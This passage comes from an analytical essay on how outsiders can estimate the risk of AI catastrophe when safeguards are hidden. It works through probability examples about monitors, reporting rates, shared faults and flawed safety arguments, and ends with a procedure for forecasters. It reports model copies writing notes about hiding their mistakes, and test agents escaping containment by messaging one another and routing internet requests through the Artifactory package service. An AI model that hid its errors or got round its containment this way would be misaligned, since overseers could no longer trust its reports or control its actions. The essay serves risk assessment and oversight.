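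4. **Who can override a refusal, and how often they have.** If a safety team refuses to approve a release and the chief executive can approve it anyway, outsiders should know that and the number of times it has happened. The rule costs nothing to publish and changes slowly. It ranks fourth because such decisions are rare, so a year's record may contain one or two cases, or none. Companies should give the job title and leave out the person's name, to avoid pointing out whom to threaten or bribe.

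5. **How long skilled testers took to defeat each safeguard.** This would rank higher if it were harmless, since it measures the strength of a filter more directly than anything else here. But exact figures would show attackers which company to try first, and they go out of date with the next update. A broad band, such as "more than 100 hours", gives away less.

6. **The company's own estimate of the residual risk.** It is no use to an attacker, and a change from one quarter to the next would be worth asking about. It comes last because outsiders can't check it, and because a company that had published the first four facts honestly would have given them much of what they need to make their own.

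## A worked estimate, and what the cases have in common

People have misjudged hidden safeguards and hidden programmes in both directions, and insiders were often as badly informed as outsiders.

| Case | Who was in the dark | Their mistake | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman launch locks, until 1977 | The defence secretary and the public | Thought crews needed a secret code from outside | A former launch officer, then old manuals and an internal history |
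| Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, 1979 | Some Western scientists | Believed the story about bad meat | A Russian president's admission, then fieldwork in the city |
| Iraqi weapons, 2002 | American intelligence agencies | Believed in stockpiles that did not exist | A search of the country after the invasion |
| AI help for laboratory novices, 2025 | Forecasters | Expected AI to help more than it did | A randomised trial |
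| Anthropic's filters for contractors, 2025–26 | Anthropic and the public | Thought the filters were on | Anthropic's own staff, after eleven months |
| OpenAI's hacking tests, 2026 | OpenAI's security staff and the public | Thought the agents could not get out | The victim, a security alert and outside investigators |

In all three safeguard cases (the locks, the filters and the hacking tests), people trusted the safeguards too much. All three cases show this error partly because a safeguard that works better than people feared seldom makes the news. But people who rely on a safeguard also get no sign that it is off until somebody tests it. People both underestimated and overestimated hidden dangers, so a forecaster who always assumed the worst would have been right about Sverdlovsk but wrong about Iraq.

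Apart from Yeltsin's admission, official statements corrected few of these mistakes. More often, someone investigated or found a record written for another purpose. McNamara learned about the locks after about forty years, and the truth about Sverdlovsk came out after thirteen. METR came closest to judging hidden safeguards correctly in advance, in May 2026, after seeing the companies' private information.

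Nothing has corrected the 2013 estimate of the risk of accidental nuclear war, because no such war has happened. No AI catastrophe has happened either, so estimates of that risk also have to allow for mistakes that nobody has found yet.

### One safeguard in three possible states

Suppose an AI company says that a monitor stops its agents from breaking out of their test systems. An outside forecaster cannot inspect the monitor, so the estimate has to account for the chance that the company's description is wrong. The numbers in this example are invented.

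| State of the monitor | Chance of this state | Fails in | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works as described | 60% | 1% of attempts | 0.6% |
| Works partly | 30% | 10% of attempts | 3% |
| Ineffective | 10% | 60% of attempts | 6% |
| All three | 100% | | 9.6% |

Each state's contribution is its probability multiplied by the failure rate in that state. This is the blend from the biology forecasts with a third possibility added. The average, 9.6%, is almost ten times what a forecaster would get by believing the company. Nearly two thirds of it comes from the 10% chance that the monitor is ineffective.

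The forecaster should therefore care most about ruling out the last row, in which the monitor is ineffective. If an inspector ruled out that row and learned nothing else, the average would fall to 4%. If the company instead made the monitor ten times better in the state where it already works, the average would fall only to 9.1%.

### What a quiet year is worth

Suppose a year passes with five serious attempts and the public hears of no failure. How far the estimate should fall depends on what share of failures would become public.

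If every failure would become public, silence means the monitor stopped all five attempts. The chance of that is 0.99⁵ = 95.1% if it works as described, 0.9⁵ = 59.0% if it works partly, and 0.4⁵ = 1.0% if it is ineffective. Multiplying by the starting chances gives 57.1%, 17.7% and 0.1%, which add up to 74.9%. Dividing each by that total gives the new chances.

If only one failure in five becomes public, the chance that an attempt leads to a reported failure is a fifth of the failure rate, or 0.2%, 2% and 12% in the three states. The chances of a year with no reported failure are then 0.998⁵, 0.98⁵ and 0.88⁵.

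| State of the monitor | Starting chance | Silence if every failure is public | New chance | Silence if one in five is public | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works as described | 60% | 95.1% | 76.2% | 99.0% | 64.7% |
| Works partly | 30% | 59.0% | 23.7% | 90.4% | 29.5% |
| Ineffective | 10% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 52.8% | 5.7% |
| Average failure chance | 9.6% | | 3.2% | | 7.1% |

With full reporting, one quiet year almost rules out an ineffective monitor and cuts the estimate by two thirds. With poor reporting, a quiet year is more likely than not even if the monitor is ineffective, so the estimate falls by only about a quarter. Bringing the estimate down to 3.2% would then take about 30 quiet attempts, or six years at this rate, and the monitor would have to stay the same throughout.

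Good reporting also protects an honest company when something goes wrong. Suppose the public hears of exactly one failure in the five attempts. If every failure becomes public, the monitor must have stopped the other four attempts, and the estimate rises only from 9.6% to 10.9%. If only a fifth of failures become public, there may have been others that nobody has heard about, and the estimate rises to 35%.

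To get a yearly risk, the forecaster multiplies by the number of attempts and by the chance that a failure ends in catastrophe. If that chance is 1 in 100, the risk starts at about 1 in 210 a year. After the quiet year, it falls to about 1 in 620 with full reporting and 1 in 280 with poor reporting.

### How much of the record is missing

A reporting rate of one in five is plausible. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a series of filters between an incident and a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system caused it, and tell someone who reports it. If each of these three filters let through 60% of the incidents that reached it, about 22% of all incidents would reach the database. Dramatic harm to vocal, English-speaking victims reaches it more often than slow or diffuse harm.

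Incidents inside companies go through similar filters. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) collects examples of how much first searches missed. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of the model wrote notes to themselves about hiding their mistakes. OpenAI's monitor, which checked 20% of the samples, caught this six weeks later. Anthropic's first scan for break-ins found three incidents and missed a fourth. At Hugging Face, the first automated scan found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys that a later reconstruction recovered.

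A monitor that checks one sample in five is much better at finding repeated behavior than single events. It has a 99% chance of catching at least one instance of something a model does 20 times, but only a 20% chance of catching something the model does once.

Outsiders cannot work out the true reporting rate from public reports alone. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searched the social network X for cases of AI deception, concluded that its data almost certainly understate the problem, but could not determine by how much without the developers' own monitoring data.

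Counting all the runs helps because it includes those in which nothing happened. Lemieux and Abouzeid single out a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs in July 2026. That is a rate of 8.2%. If the runs were alike, the true rate was probably between about 4% and 15%. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters, so the figure does not apply to public use.

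### Faults that several safeguards share

Three independent layers that each fail 10% of the time all fail in 0.1% of attempts. Adding a 5% chance of a single fault that disables all three raises this to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, which is 51 times as high. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared fault, so improving the individual layers would barely reduce it.

| Change to the safeguards | Chance that everything fails |
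|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Add a layer that fails 1 time in 1,000, but that the shared fault also disables | 5.0% |
| Halve the chance of the shared fault | 2.6% |
| Add a layer that fails half the time, but that the shared fault cannot reach | 2.5% |

The mediocre layer in the last row is worth far more than the excellent one in the second. Dung and Mai (2025) likewise argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that research on a technique that fails for different reasons from the others can deserve priority over research on a more reliable one that fails when they do.

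Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended with seven conditions in which such techniques might fail. The three techniques that are easiest to add to today's training methods share almost all their weaknesses, so a company that counts three training methods as three layers of protection probably has fewer than three. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a system learned to behave well in training but generalized that lesson dangerously to new situations. The analysis was exploratory and based on argument, not experiments. It also left out monitoring, so it can't show whether a company's training and its monitors would fail together.

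In the Hugging Face attack, two seemingly separate safeguards, the ban on contact between agents and the ban on internet access, both depended on Artifactory, an internal service that supplied the agents with software packages. According to OpenAI, the agents left messages for one another in Artifactory and also tricked it into sending internet requests for them. An outsider who counted two separate restrictions would have multiplied their failure rates, even though both could fail through Artifactory.

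Using AI to check AI may create another shared fault. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers a company that uses similar models to write, defend and test its software. The models may all have the same blind spot, so the ones defending and testing the software may miss a flaw introduced by the one that wrote it. The paper also cites evidence that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it.

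A fault can also disable a safeguard and the reporting at once, as happened with Anthropic's filters for contractors. Suppose that in the earlier example every failure becomes public unless the monitor is ineffective, in which case none does. A quiet year is then more likely if the monitor is ineffective. After such a year, the chance that it is ineffective rises from 10% to 11.8% and the average failure chance rises from 9.6% to 9.8%, so the forecaster should be slightly more worried.

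### When the argument itself is wrong

Leaving out a shared fault is one way in which a whole estimate can be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a general correction for such errors. A report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion gives the chance only on the assumption that its argument is sound. The full probability is:

*P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)*

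In their example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. Multiplying these gives one in a million for the second half of the formula. The full estimate is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

If anything, one in a thousand understates the chance that the report is wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also looked at a safety analysis for a particle collider in New York, which used about 30 steps to put the risk of one type of disaster below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least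 one error was about 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk.

The collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed a gap in the argument for its safety. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected analysis gave an even lower risk, so a flawed argument does not always underestimate the danger. But when an estimate is already tiny, allowing for error nearly always raises it, because almost any alternative is higher.

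Suppose an AI company argues that the yearly risk from its models is one in a million. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% yearly risk if it is, the forecaster's estimate should be about 1 in 2,000. The same correction would only lower an estimate of 2% to 1.95%. A company that claims a very small risk therefore has to show that its argument is reliable, which it can't do by refining the calculation.

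A second, independent argument would lower the estimate considerably. If each argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%, and the estimate falls to roughly 1 in 40,000. But the arguments, like safeguards, have to be independent. If both assume the monitor was on, both are wrong if it was off.

Some errors come from leaving out a danger that nobody has imagined. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes having people write detailed disaster scenarios, asking insurance underwriters to estimate their probabilities and costs, and giving decision-makers a summary. The paper acknowledges that this cannot remove the uncertainty. A forecaster still needs to include a probability for routes to catastrophe that nobody has listed, even though that number will be little better than a guess.

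### The objection that these numbers are too unreliable

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on numbers like these. Their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is mainly about human extinction. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past events, a reliable theory, or a good forecasting record. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has similar past events or a reliable theory for extinction from AI.

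A forecaster's good record does not help much either, because scoring rules barely penalize errors about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecaster who always knows the true probability with one who is just as good but never goes below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule, and around a trillion with the Brier score. They also object on political grounds, arguing that a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom and that a number reasonable people can reject does not provide one.

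They are right about single figures for the chance of extinction. Their argument is weaker against estimates of how often a safeguard fails, because people can count those failures. It is strongest against estimates of the last term in the risk formula, the chance that a failure ends in catastrophe, because there are almost no comparable cases.

Publishing a range makes an unreliable input less misleading. The most doubtful number in the monitor example is the 10% chance that the monitor is ineffective. If we vary that from 3% to 30% and keep the other two states in the same proportion to each other, the average chance of failure ranges from 5.7% to 20.8%. The input varies tenfold, but the result varies less than fourfold. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) do this more thoroughly in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They ask experts for a most likely value and a range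 for each step of an attack, then combine these by random draws, as the 2013 nuclear study did. They have mostly tested the method on hacking, where there is more data than for other AI risks.

Conditional forecasts can show why people disagree. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to the essay, Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus imagines two people. One puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, and the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1%. The other puts them at 10% and 80%. If the attack happened, the first would raise their estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand and the second only to 10.2%, because the first had thought the attack much less likely.

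Her example also shows, apparently by accident, how such questions expose mistakes. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one in a thousand risk after it, is one in 100,000, which is already ten times the total risk the first person claimed. Anyone who gave those three answers would have to change at least one.

Forecasts of smaller events can be publicly proved wrong. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow, and to $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's next figure will be a useful but imperfect check, because the slow and rapid scenarios describe progress up to 2030. The experts' answers also imply about a 16% chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event by 2031.

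Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of this kind, but would say that skill at them proves little about skill at forecasting extinction. That is true for most small events, but forecasts of safeguard failures are more informative because a catastrophe would have to begin with such a failure. A forecaster who correctly predicts how many attempts there will be, and how many will get past the safeguards, has tested estimates of two of the three terms in the formula. Ord and colleagues similarly suggest using smaller disasters to check a model of larger ones.

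*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that doing nothing is also a choice, so people who manage risks have to work with rough and contested probabilities. Often they need to know only whether the risk is above or below some level. Suppose a public log of when safeguards were on would cost $20 million a year and prevent one in ten catastrophes, each of which would do $1 trillion of damage. The log is worth its cost if the yearly risk of catastrophe is above 1 in 5,000. Estimates of 1 in 50 and 1 in 2,000 differ by a factor of 40, but both are high enough to justify the log.

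The objection is harder to answer for an expensive measure. If a year's pause in development would cost $100 billion and prevent half of all catastrophes, and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, the pause pays for itself only when the yearly risk is above 20%. If the damage would be $10 trillion, the threshold falls to 2%. The case for a pause therefore depends on the numbers that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

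They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whoever turns out to be right about AI. Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, whistleblower protection and developer transparency. It also calls on governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. Most of these policies would give outside forecasters information they lack, so people on both sides of the argument about probabilities have reason to support them.

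The two sides still disagree about restrictions on AI. In the first essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. Hickman asks by how much. The question is fair because a claim that a policy makes a disaster more likely is itself a claim about probabilities and needs the same kind of support as any other.

An estimate can also be useful when nobody trusts the final figure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests that researchers can still ask which assumptions matter most, what evidence would change the answer, and which measures would work under many conditions. In the monitor example, this means finding out whether the monitor is ineffective and what share of failures becomes public.

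### A procedure for an outside forecaster

1. Write down the event, with a threshold, a place and a closing date, so that two strangers would agree on whether it had happened. Estimate misuse and loss of control separately.

2. Split each risk into the number of serious attempts a year, the chance that every safeguard fails, and the chance that such a failure ends in catastrophe. Give each a low, a middle and a high value.

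3. List every route to the model, including contractors, employees and test runs. For each route, note which safeguards the company says it applies, and whether anyone outside the company has checked.

4. For each safeguard, write down the chance that it works as described, works partly or is ineffective, and a failure rate for each state. Do not put the last chance at zero without evidence from the route in question.

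5. Look for anything that could disable several safeguards together, such as one setting, one team, one piece of software or one decision to run a test without them. Give it its own probability, and multiply the failure rates only for the cases in which it does not happen.

6. Before taking comfort from a quiet period, estimate how many attempts there were and what share of failures would have become public. Check whether the fault that worries you would also have stopped the reports.

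7. Add the chance that the whole argument is flawed, multiplied by the risk if it is. If this is larger than the rest of the estimate, stop refining the rest and look for a second argument that does not share its assumptions.

8. Ask several people to work through steps 2 to 7 without seeing one another's numbers. Let them compare reasons and revise, then combine the answers and keep the full spread.

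9. Work out which single fact would change the answer most, and ask the company for it. State in advance what the estimate would become under each possible reply, so that a refusal is also on the record.

10. Publish the range, the inputs and a few forecasts of smaller events that will resolve within a year. Score those forecasts when they resolve, and redo the estimate then, or sooner if the company changes its models or its safeguards.
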